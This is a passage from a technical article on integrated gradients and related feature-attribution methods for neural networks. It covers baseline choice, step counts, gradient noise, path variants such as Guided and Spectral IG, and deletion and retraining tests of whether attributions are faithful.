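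Sturmfels and colleagues compared image baselines on 1,000 photographs that the Inception V4 network classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the top ones with either an average value or a blurred version, and measured how far the logit for the correct class fell. Random noise and examples from the training data did best on most of these tests. The blurred baseline did equally well when the pixels were replaced by blurring, which suggests that a baseline's score depends partly on its resemblance to the replacement method. When they instead deleted a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because objects in photographs tend to be near the middle. Sturmfels and colleagues declined to name a best baseline.

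*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more recent figures for the network ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. On DiffID, a score for which higher is better, integrated gradients got 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input, so changing the baseline nearly doubled the score. Scores varied less for methods that follow a different path from the baseline to the input.

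Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images is a fair warning for photographs but too strong as a general rule. In white handwriting on a black page, black represents the absence of ink, so a black baseline is reasonable. Even there, it gives no credit to black pixels, such as the gaps on the left of a 3, which a network may partly rely on to tell a 3 from an 8.

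### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a whole dataset. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, defined it as the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

The E is an average over random draws of a baseline x′ from the data and a position α between 0 and 1. A program draws one of each, computes the gradient at that point on the path, multiplies it by the displacement from the baseline to the input, and repeats this until the average settles. Because the program doesn't need to complete the path for any one baseline, the method takes little enough computation to use during training. The attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the data.

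With baselines drawn from data, a black pixel can get credit from any baseline in which it isn't black, but some of the blind spot remains. In a linear model, the positive and negative displacements average out, and each attribution equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so a feature at its average value gets zero. The user also has to choose the data. An applicant's loan score looks different when compared with all applicants than with only those the bank approved, and in fairness work the baselines may come from a particular group of people.

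Erion and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with correlated features, using 900 examples for training and 100 for testing. They masked either the features with the highest attributions or the rest, and used 18 measures of the effect on the model. On the measure that keeps the features with the most positive attributions and sets the rest to their means, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667, the raw gradient 0.096 and a random ranking 0.033.

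The raw gradient probably scored near chance because it isn't multiplied by the feature's difference from a baseline. The gradient shows whether increasing a feature would raise the output, but not whether the feature's current value is above or below the baseline. On the corresponding measure that ignores the signs of attributions, the raw gradient did much better, scoring 0.838, compared with 0.906 for expected gradients, 0.905 for integrated gradients and 0.593 for chance.

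Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 measures. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but their calculation treats the measures as independent, even though all of them score attributions on the same kind of synthetic task. Most of the margins were also small (under 2% on the measure above). The benchmark gives a strong reason to prefer either method to the raw gradient for this purpose, but only a weak reason to prefer expected gradients to integrated gradients.

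### Weighted and neutral baselines

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that expected gradients counts good and bad baselines equally. Their method computes integrated gradients for each baseline separately and ranks the features by the result. It then counts how many top-ranked features it must mask to halve the model's output. A baseline that needs fewer gets a larger weight in the final average. (In their printed pseudocode, the two branches of the search for this number are the wrong way round.)

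Across six networks, with five to ten baselines per image, the weighting improved on expected gradients by 24 to 35% in a deletion test, which masks the top-ranked pixels and measures how fast the output falls. Some of this gain is expected, because the weights come from a deletion test on the same image. In a separate test, Tran and colleagues report gains of 10 to 17% in the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and human outlines of the object, but their scores for VGG19, 0.427 and 0.457, imply a gain of 7%, not the stated 15%. This overlap also doesn't show that the model used those pixels.

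Because the weighting gives each image its own mixture of baselines, the attributions for two images no longer share a reference. Tran and colleagues prove that completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance still hold, but linearity doesn't in general, because the weights depend on the model. The masking step also needs a neutral value for the masked pixels, which raises the original problem of choosing a neutral baseline again.

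Another approach is to choose a baseline for which the model's prediction is neutral. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposed one where the model's output has maximum entropy, meaning that every class is equally probable. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the idea that such a baseline has "no information". The attributions then explain why the model isn't undecided, which is a clear and often useful question. With a thousand classes, each has a probability of 0.001 at this baseline, which nearly meets the 2017 condition of a zero score, but with two classes each has a probability of 0.5, which is far from zero. An undecided prediction also doesn't guarantee an empty input. A picture of a cat next to a dog might get 50% for each, but it would poorly represent the absence of animals.

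### Computing the sum

In practice, the integral becomes an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

This version, from the 2017 paper, divides the line into m steps and takes the gradient at the far end of each. The completeness gap, the computed sum of the attributions minus the true change in output, provides a check on the approximation.

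One example is the model F = sigmoid(10(x₁ + x₂) − 5), where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the output rises from 0.007 to almost exactly 1. By symmetry, each feature should get half of this change of 0.993.

| Steps | Attribution of each feature | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.066 | −0.927 |
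| 5 | 0.485 | 0.971 | −0.022 |
| 20 | 0.495 | 0.989 | −0.004 |
| 100 | 0.496 | 0.993 | −0.0007 |
| Exact value | 0.497 | 0.993 | 0 |

Most of the rise happens between α = 0.1 and α = 0.4, where the output goes from 0.05 to 0.95. A two-step approximation uses the gradients at α = 0.5 and α = 1, so it misses this rise. The raw gradient, taken only at α = 1, is about 0.000003 for each feature.

Too few points can also give too large a sum. If the program takes the gradient at the midpoint of each step, two steps put one point at α = 0.25, where the slope is steepest, and the sum comes to 2.5. With 20 steps, midpoints reduce the gap to 0.0003, less than a tenth of the gap in the table, without extra computation. This model's logit, 10(x₁ + x₂) − 5, is linear, so a single point gives its exact attribution of 10 per feature.

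*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error. For m equal steps, the bound is the average absolute rate of change of the slope along the line, divided by 2m. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound, and a model whose slope changes abruptly needs more steps. The paper uses the bound to place the points where they reduce the error most, instead of spacing them evenly.

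Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advised adding steps whenever the completeness check failed. They used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Later experience is similar for images but points to higher numbers for language models:

- *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions for AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a 300-step reference and found 128 steps sufficient.
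- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap stopped shrinking noticeably at around 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral language models. Qwen converged more slowly, and the study used 1,000 for it.
- *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. That took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 for 2,048 steps throughout.

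No fixed number of steps is enough for every model, or even for every input to one model. A practical procedure is to start with perhaps 50 steps for an image or 500 for a language model, then double the number until the individual attributions stop changing and the gap between their sum and the change in output is a small percentage of that change. This percentage means little when the input and baseline have nearly the same output, so Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing the gap with the size of the output instead. Expected gradients needs more samples for the same accuracy because it samples baselines as well as positions along the path.

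### What a small completeness gap doesn't show

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the completeness gap equals the error in the numerical integral for the total. Exact attributions sum to the true change in the output, so any difference must come from the numerical integration. A small gap is therefore evidence only that the total is accurate.

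The individual attributions can still be wrong, because their errors can cancel, so they need their own check. Take the model F = h(x₁) − h(x₂), where h(x) = sigmoid(20x − 5), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 0 at both ends. A single step at α = 1 gives attributions of about 0.000006 and −0.000006, which sum to exactly 0, so the gap is 0, but the correct attributions are 0.993 and −0.993. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides an output among the routes through a network, made both checks on 1,012 images of the digit 3 with a black baseline. The completeness error was typically below 1% of the change in output, even with few steps. The study also compared each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps, and at 64 steps the errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

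A small gap also doesn't show that the baseline is a good choice. In the sigmoid example, a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) is past the steep part of the curve, where the output is already 0.993. Each feature's attribution falls from 0.497 to 0.003, but enough steps still make the gap arbitrarily small. If the baseline is the input itself, every attribution is 0 and the gap is exactly 0 with a single step.

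### What to report

Because these choices can change the result so much, an attribution is hard to interpret without them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and they fill it in for a hypothetical image classifier:

| What to state | Their example |
|---|---|
| The model, its training and the output explained | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet; logit of the predicted class |
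| What counts as a feature, and how the display transforms the numbers | Single pixels |
| The baseline or set of baselines | The input, blurred with a width of 30 pixels |
| What it means for a feature to be absent | It takes its value in the one baseline |
| The path and the number of steps | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Which axioms hold | The six in the 2017 paper |
| Numerical error, and random seeds if there is sampling | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
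| Whether the attribution changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised | It changes with random weights |
| One measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability | 0.74 for inserting pixels in order of attribution; 0.18 for the largest change under small perturbations |
| Known ways the method could fail here | Saturation; partly blurred images unlike the training data |

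This is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, not an established standard. Their example omits how the attributions are displayed, and that choice can hide a finding. In the 2017 paper's retinal image, lesion edges had positive attributions and lesion interiors had negative ones, which showed that the network focused on the boundaries. Sturmfels and colleagues plot absolute values, capped at the 99th percentile, which would make edges and interiors look alike.

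The checklist also includes which baseline a study used, but not why it was chosen or whether another baseline would have changed the result. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression* (2026) covers both points for a model that detects depression from electrical recordings of the brain. It computed attributions for 4,000 correctly detected samples, with 100 steps and two baselines. One baseline was all zeros, to represent the absence of a signal. The other was random noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings, but without their patterns in time.

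## How averaging along the path smooths the gradient, and what noise remains

Attribution maps for photographs often look speckled, with high values on scattered background pixels. Much of this speckle remains even when the completeness gap is negligible, so adding steps won't remove it. It comes from the gradients, which can differ sharply between almost identical inputs. Averaging the gradients along a path reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

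### Why raw gradients are erratic

ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, so a network built from it consists of linear pieces. The gradient stays constant while the same units are active and jumps when the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. A deep network has so many of these boundaries that an invisible change to a photograph can cross several.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed the effect in a trained Inception network. They gradually added random noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and plotted the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The slopes fluctuated strongly, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

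Depth makes the problem worse. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slopes drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, and the slope at one input was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, which leaves about 0.001 after ten. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input. With batch normalization, a standard rescaling of each layer's values, it falls in these networks as one over the square root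 of the depth, to about 0.1 after 100 layers.

These figures are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected gradients to become less noisy as a network learns. The theorem also assumes "typical" inputs, which share only a quarter of the units in each layer. Two nearly identical photographs share far more, so their gradients should be more alike than the theorem implies. The fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues plotted are more direct evidence for trained networks.

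### How the average responds to a small change

The one-variable example from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows the benefit of averaging. The raw gradient drops from 1 to 0 as x passes 1. With a baseline of 0, the path-averaged gradient is 1 up to that point and 1/x beyond it. At x = 1.01 it is still 0.99, because only the last hundredth of the path lies beyond x = 1.

A general bound follows from the same idea. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. Keep the baseline fixed and move the input by a distance d. The point at fraction α of the path moves only αd, so the gradient there changes by at most Lαd. Averaging over the path gives

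change in path-averaged gradient ≤ ∫₀¹ Lαd dα = Ld/2

If the raw gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the path-averaged gradient changes at a rate of at most L/2. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of 0, the raw gradient is 2x and the path average is x, so the average changes exactly half as fast.

A factor of two is a modest guarantee. The average can do much better when the gradient fluctuates in different directions at different points, because the fluctuations then partly cancel. Suppose that each of m gradients along the path contains noise of variance s², and that the noise at any two points has correlation r. The variance of their mean adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

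variance = (1/m²) × [ms² + m(m − 1)rs²] = s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

The second term shrinks as m grows, but the first doesn't. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of s².

| Correlation | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.501 |

Averaging 100 points with independent noise reduces the typical error, the square root of the variance, to a tenth of its original size. If the noise has a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of points, the error can't fall below about a third with any number of points. Assuming the same correlation for every pair is a simplification, because adding steps to a real path puts the points closer together, where their gradients are more alike. The extra steps bring the sum closer to the exact integral, but they can't remove fluctuations in the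 integral itself.

Calling these fluctuations noise is partly a judgement. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might really matter to the network.

### When the average still jumps

The bound of L/2 doesn't apply to a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps and L is therefore not finite. Usually the path crosses a kink at an angle, and the average gradient still changes gradually, as in the one-variable example. But if a kink runs along the path, the average can jump too.

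Lundstrom and colleagues give the example F = |x₁ − x₂| with a baseline of (0, 0). When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is slightly above 1, the first feature's slope is −1 along the whole path, so its attribution is −1. If x₂ drops to slightly below 1, the whole path moves to the other side of the kink at x₁ = x₂, and the attribution becomes +1. The attribution jumps by 2 however small the change in x₂, even though the output stays close to 0.

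*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) extends the bound to ReLU networks by applying it to a slightly blurred version of the network, which averages the original's output over copies of the input with random noise added. The blurred network has a finite L, but the known upper limit on L grows as the blur shrinks, so the guarantee is weak when the blurred network is close to the original.

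### Averaging around the input instead

The gradient of such a blurred network is what SmoothGrad estimates. Smilkov and colleagues' method adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n

Here ∇F is the gradient and each εₖ is a new sample of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. In 200 random photographs, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare with.

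SmoothGrad measures the model's response near the input, while the path-averaged gradient measures it along the whole path from the baseline. In the one-variable example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have to fall five standard deviations below its mean to reach the part where the function rises, so SmoothGrad gives practically 0, while the path-averaged gradient is ½. SmoothGrad steadies the gradient, but it doesn't solve saturation unless the noise is large enough to leave the flat region. It needs no baseline, and its values don't sum to any change in output.

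SmoothGrad's random noise can also push a nearly white pixel past white, to a value that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad itself adds, and puts its share at up to 12.6%. Points on a straight line between two valid images always stay within range.

Computing integrated gradients for many noisy copies of the input and averaging the results combines the two averages. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made the maps more coherent, but 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradients. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes this family of methods, which add noise to make the maps less noisy, from methods such as guided back-propagation, which change how gradients are computed.

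### What multiplying by the displacement does

Multiplying a feature's path-averaged gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline scales signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make any single attribution more reliable, but it does change which features stand out. With a black baseline, the same error in the average gradient shifts the attribution of a pixel with brightness 0.9 nine times as much as that of a pixel with brightness 0.1.

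Multiplication also makes maps look simpler and sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A border between black and white areas creates an edge in the map even if the gradients have no edge there. A sharp map is therefore weak evidence that the gradients contain little noise.

The displacement also lets an attribution change faster. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if no slope exceeds M and a feature has a range of R, its integrated gradient changes by at most M + LR/2 per unit of input. The M term comes from the displacement, and LR/2 from the smoothed gradient. The M term remains even in a linear model, where a feature further from its baseline should get a larger attribution.

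### Noise from the saturated part of the path

Integrated gradients is supposed to capture the part of the path where the output rises. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. For each photograph, they split the integral at the first point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change and compared the attributions from the two parts.

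| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average start of the saturated part (α) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of its attributions, relative to the first part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Similarity of the full map to the saturated part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of the full map to the first part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Size here is the square root of the sum of squared attributions, and similarity is the cosine between two maps, which is 1 when they are proportional. In all three networks, the saturated part accounts for a tenth of the change in output but dominates the map. This is consistent with completeness, which constrains only the sum of the attributions. For example, attributions of +5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, but both are prominent in the map.

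The saturated part of the line contributes disproportionately to its effect on the output, but its contribution can be roughly proportional to its length. In Inception-v3, it covers 72% of the line on average, about 2.6 times as much as the first part, which is close to the 2.48 ratio of their contributions.

Miglani and colleagues proposed keeping only the first part, which they call Split IG. Its attributions sum to 90% of the change in output instead of all of it. They tested it by removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels and comparing the effects on the model, where a larger difference indicates a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the first part scored 0.284, the full integral 0.249 and the saturated part 0.157. The first part also changed less under small perturbations of the input. They advise users to plot the output and the gradient's size along the path before relying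 on the total. These plots require hardly any extra computation.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) explains how flat stretches can contribute so much. The output can stay level along the path while the gradient remains large, because most of the gradient points in directions that the path doesn't take. In the paper's example, the gradient was more than ten times as large as the rate of change along the path. The part of the gradient perpendicular to the path adds nothing to the sum of the attributions, but it changes the attributions of individual pixels. It would mostly average out if it pointed in unrelated directions at successive points. However, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points tend to be correlated, which corresponds to r above zero in the variance formula.

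They list three other explanations from earlier work: a sharply curved output surface, errors in approximating the integral, and the choice of baseline. Their own experiments support the curvature explanation. They found images that lie very close to the straight line but have much higher or lower scores, so the surface around the line must be steep.

### Guided IG: moving the least sensitive pixels first

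Kapishnikov and colleagues' remedy, Guided IG, lets the model determine the path:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input, and credit each with its slope times the distance moved.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

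The path leaves a pixel with a steep slope unchanged until its slope has fallen or the other pixels have finished changing, so less of its noise accumulates. The resulting path can stray far from the straight line and pass through odd mixtures of baseline and input. The user can limit this by setting anchors, points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With more anchors, the result gets closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

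In one test, Kapishnikov and colleagues took a path from an image through two random points and back, and argued that every pixel's attribution over this closed loop should be zero. For an Inception network, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of that of integrated gradients. However, a method that selects small slopes tends to produce small attributions, which lowers this error whether or not the attributions are more accurate.

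Another test measured how well the attributions separated the object in a photograph from the background, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet with the same network, integrated gradients scored 0.655, Guided IG 0.712 and integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies 0.773. An edge detector that ignores the model scored 0.610. On 165 retinal images, integrated gradients scored 0.833. Guided IG scored only 0.619 without anchors, but 0.863 with 20 anchors. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies also did badly on these images, at 0.637, perhaps because signs of disease in the retina are small and averaging spreads the attributions out.

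Later tests of Guided IG gave conflicting results. It beat integrated gradients on ImageNet in the comparison in the next subsection, but Myana and colleagues found that its maps overlapped less with object outlines than integrated gradients' maps did on all six networks they tested. Guided IG is also slow because each step depends on the one before, so a program can't compute the gradients for one image in parallel. Myana and colleagues found that each step took about 20 times as much computing time as a step of integrated gradients.

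Guided IG keeps completeness and implementation invariance but loses linearity. Take the model x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). For x₁x₂ alone, the slopes stay equal, so both features move together and each gets 0.5. For 0.1x₁ alone, x₁ gets 0.1. Linearity would require x₁ to get 0.6 and x₂ to get 0.5 in the combined model. But at the baseline of the combined model, x₁ has a slope of 0.1 and x₂ a slope of 0, so x₂ moves first, while the output stays at 0. Then x₁ moves and gets the whole 1.1. A much smaller extra term would have the same effect, so a tiny change in the model can shift all the credit two features shared to one of them.

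*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the model to construct the baseline as well as the path. The method starts at the input and repeatedly alters it so that the network's internal representation moves towards that of an example from another class. The final altered input is the baseline, and the steps in reverse form the path. Because the path depends on the activations in a hidden layer, two networks with identical outputs can get different attributions, which violates implementation invariance.

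### Spectral IG: adding coarse structure first

The straight line brings in the outline of an object and its finest texture at the same rate. Spectral IG, from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026), introduces the coarse structure first. For each colour channel, it does the following:

1. Subtract the baseline from the input, which gives a grid of differences.
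2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits the grid into simple patterns and gives each one a size. Every pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and together they add up to the original grid.
3. Starting from the baseline, fade in the patterns from largest to smallest.
4. At each step, multiply every pixel's slope by the distance it has just moved, and add up the results.

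An overlap setting controls how much the patterns fade in at the same time. At the recommended value of 0.4, the largest pattern fades in between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest between about 0.6 and 1. An overlap of 1 gives the straight-line path. In natural photographs, the large patterns usually represent broad shapes, but this is only an observed tendency. For any given number of patterns, using the largest ones gives the closest possible approximation to the grid, but it doesn't guarantee that the attributions are faithful to the model.

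The main test measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as pixels return in order of attribution and how quickly it falls as they disappear. The DiffID score is the difference between the two results. On ImageNet, the scores were:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
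| Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred image | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG also came first on all three networks in a test designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the answer. But with ResNet18 it came behind Blur IG on photographs of pets and of flowers. Part of its lead over integrated gradients comes from the black baseline used for integrated gradients, since just switching to a blurred baseline nearly doubles that method's score on ResNet18. Spectral IG took 16% longer per image. In a small trial on text, it approached the performance of integrated gradients only with a large overlap, where the two paths are nearly the same.

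Spectral IG's path doesn't depend on the model, so linearity and completeness hold. The proof of symmetry covers only rotations and reflections of the image, not swaps of two arbitrary pixels. Spectral IG also doesn't satisfy non-decreasing positivity, because pixels can reverse direction along the path. Suppose three pixels of a two-by-two image change by 1 and the fourth doesn't change. The largest pattern includes all four, so at an overlap of 0.4 the fourth pixel rises to about 0.41 before later patterns bring it back to 0. It can therefore get a nonzero attribution, even a negative one, although its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

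### Entropy-Regularized IG: limiting the weight of steep slopes

Entropy-Regularized IG (November 2026) keeps the straight line and changes how the features share the credit at each step. Myana and colleagues take the change in output from one point on the path to the next and divide it among the features with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i. These are the most even weights that still give a required amount of emphasis to sensitive features. The temperature τ controls how even they are. When all the squared slopes are small compared with τ, as is common in saturated stretches, every feature gets nearly the same share. When some are large, those features get more. Adding up a feature's shares over all the steps gives its attribution.

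Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small change in the input into two parts. One comes from the change in the model's output along the path, and its bound includes the factor of ½ derived earlier. The other comes from changes in the weights, and its bound is proportional to 1/τ. The theory doesn't determine the best τ, so they tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3.

On six ImageNet networks, they report that the method was on average about 55 times as stable as the next best. Two of the three measures behind this figure don't adjust for the size of the attributions, which are much smaller for this method than for integrated gradients. On the measure that does, the method was 1.4 to 13 times as stable as the next best and 4 to 84 times as stable as integrated gradients. These are still large gains, but stability alone is easy to achieve. A very high τ gives every pixel the same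 share, which is perfectly stable but contains no information about the pixels.

Tests of how well the attributions rank the pixels are therefore important, and on these tests the average lead over the next best method was only 0.44%. The closest competitor was usually IDGI, an earlier method that divides each step's change in proportion to the squared slopes, so the squared slopes seem to account for most of the ranking quality, while the new weights add steadiness. The overlap with object outlines improved more clearly, reaching 0.162 on ResNet101, compared with 0.129 for SmoothGrad and 0.078 for integrated gradients. Each step took about 25% longer than for integrated gradients.

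The attributions still sum to the change in output, because the weights sum to 1 at every step. But sensitivity (b) fails, since exp(0) is 1 and even a feature with no effect gets a positive weight. If a model returns x₁ regardless of x₂, and both features go from 0 to 1, x₂ gets 42% of the credit at τ = 3. A test based on rankings wouldn't detect this, because x₂ still ranks below x₁. The weights also don't account for how far each feature moves, so pixels that match the baseline can get credit. Multiplying the model's output by a constant changes how the credit is divided.

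Squaring the slopes also removes their signs. Whenever the output rises, every feature gets positive credit for that step, including any that held the output back. Myana and colleagues tested a version that restores the signs. Its overlap with object outlines rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but it ranked pixels worse on all six networks. It was also less stable, because a slope close to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the input.

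## Testing whether an attribution can be trusted

Most comparisons in the previous section scored attributions by deleting the top-ranked pixels or measuring overlap with an object's outline. A bad score on such a test can occur because the model behaves badly, the method misplaces the credit, or the test feeds the model unnatural images. Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't separate these causes, so they turned to axioms in 2017.

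Scores that compare an attribution with an object's outline have a similar problem. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. Scoring against the insect's outline would count the leaf pixels as errors, even if the network had used the leaf as a clue.

Each later test is designed to control one of the possible causes. Retraining includes the damaged images in the model's training data, randomising the weights deliberately changes the model, and building a model by hand ensures that what it does is known.

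### Deleting the top-ranked features

The basic deletion test ranks an input's features by attribution, replaces the top 10%, for example, with a neutral value, and runs the model again. It then repeats this with larger shares of the features. The attribution passes if the output falls faster than it does when features are replaced in random order.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy after removing pixels comes from lost information. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and about five-sixths of the original drop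 came from showing the network images unlike any in its training data.

A pass therefore shows only that the output depends on the top-ranked features when they are replaced in that particular way. A failure also doesn't prove the attribution wrong. For example, if a model detects a watermark in either of two corners and a photograph has one in each, deleting one doesn't change the output, even though the model uses it.

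Replacing regions with blurred copies keeps the images more natural. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) did this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and found that integrated gradients ranked regions clearly worse than guided back-propagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The 2017 paper had rejected both of these methods for violating its axioms.

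### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with those for random rankings and for an edge detector that ignores the model.

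If a ranking is good, deleting the top-ranked pixels should remove the useful information, so lower accuracy is better. The table gives the accuracy in percent after deleting 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food 101).

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
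| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over 15 noisy copies | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| The same, with each attribution squared before averaging | 14.93 | 27.81 |

Integrated gradients did worse than chance at every level of deletion on both datasets and on ImageNet. Two smaller studies on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, also found it weak. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) took a similar result as evidence that a method that satisfies axioms still needs to be benchmarked.

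Part of the problem was that Hooker and colleagues ranked the largest positive attributions first, so the pixels that counted most strongly against the class were removed last. When they squared the attributions, which moves large negative values to the top as well, integrated gradients did slightly better than chance. They also used only 25 steps and a black baseline.

A deeper difficulty is that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explained. Suppose that every photograph of a horse has a watermark and that a model recognises horses by it. A correct attribution gives the watermark all the credit. A new network trained without the watermark learns to recognise horses by their shape, so accuracy barely falls and the correct attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is removed.

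Their demonstration on artificial data shows the same shift. They generated 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, fitted a linear model and deleted the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they counted as a fault of the simple deletion test. With retraining, it held until only the four informative features were left. But all 16 features contained the same random disturbance in different amounts, so the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to subtract it from the informative ones. These 12 are suppressor variables, like the noise measurement described earlier. Simple deletion correctly showed that the original model depended on them, and retraining correctly showed that the label could still be predicted without them.

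### Why blurred maps do well

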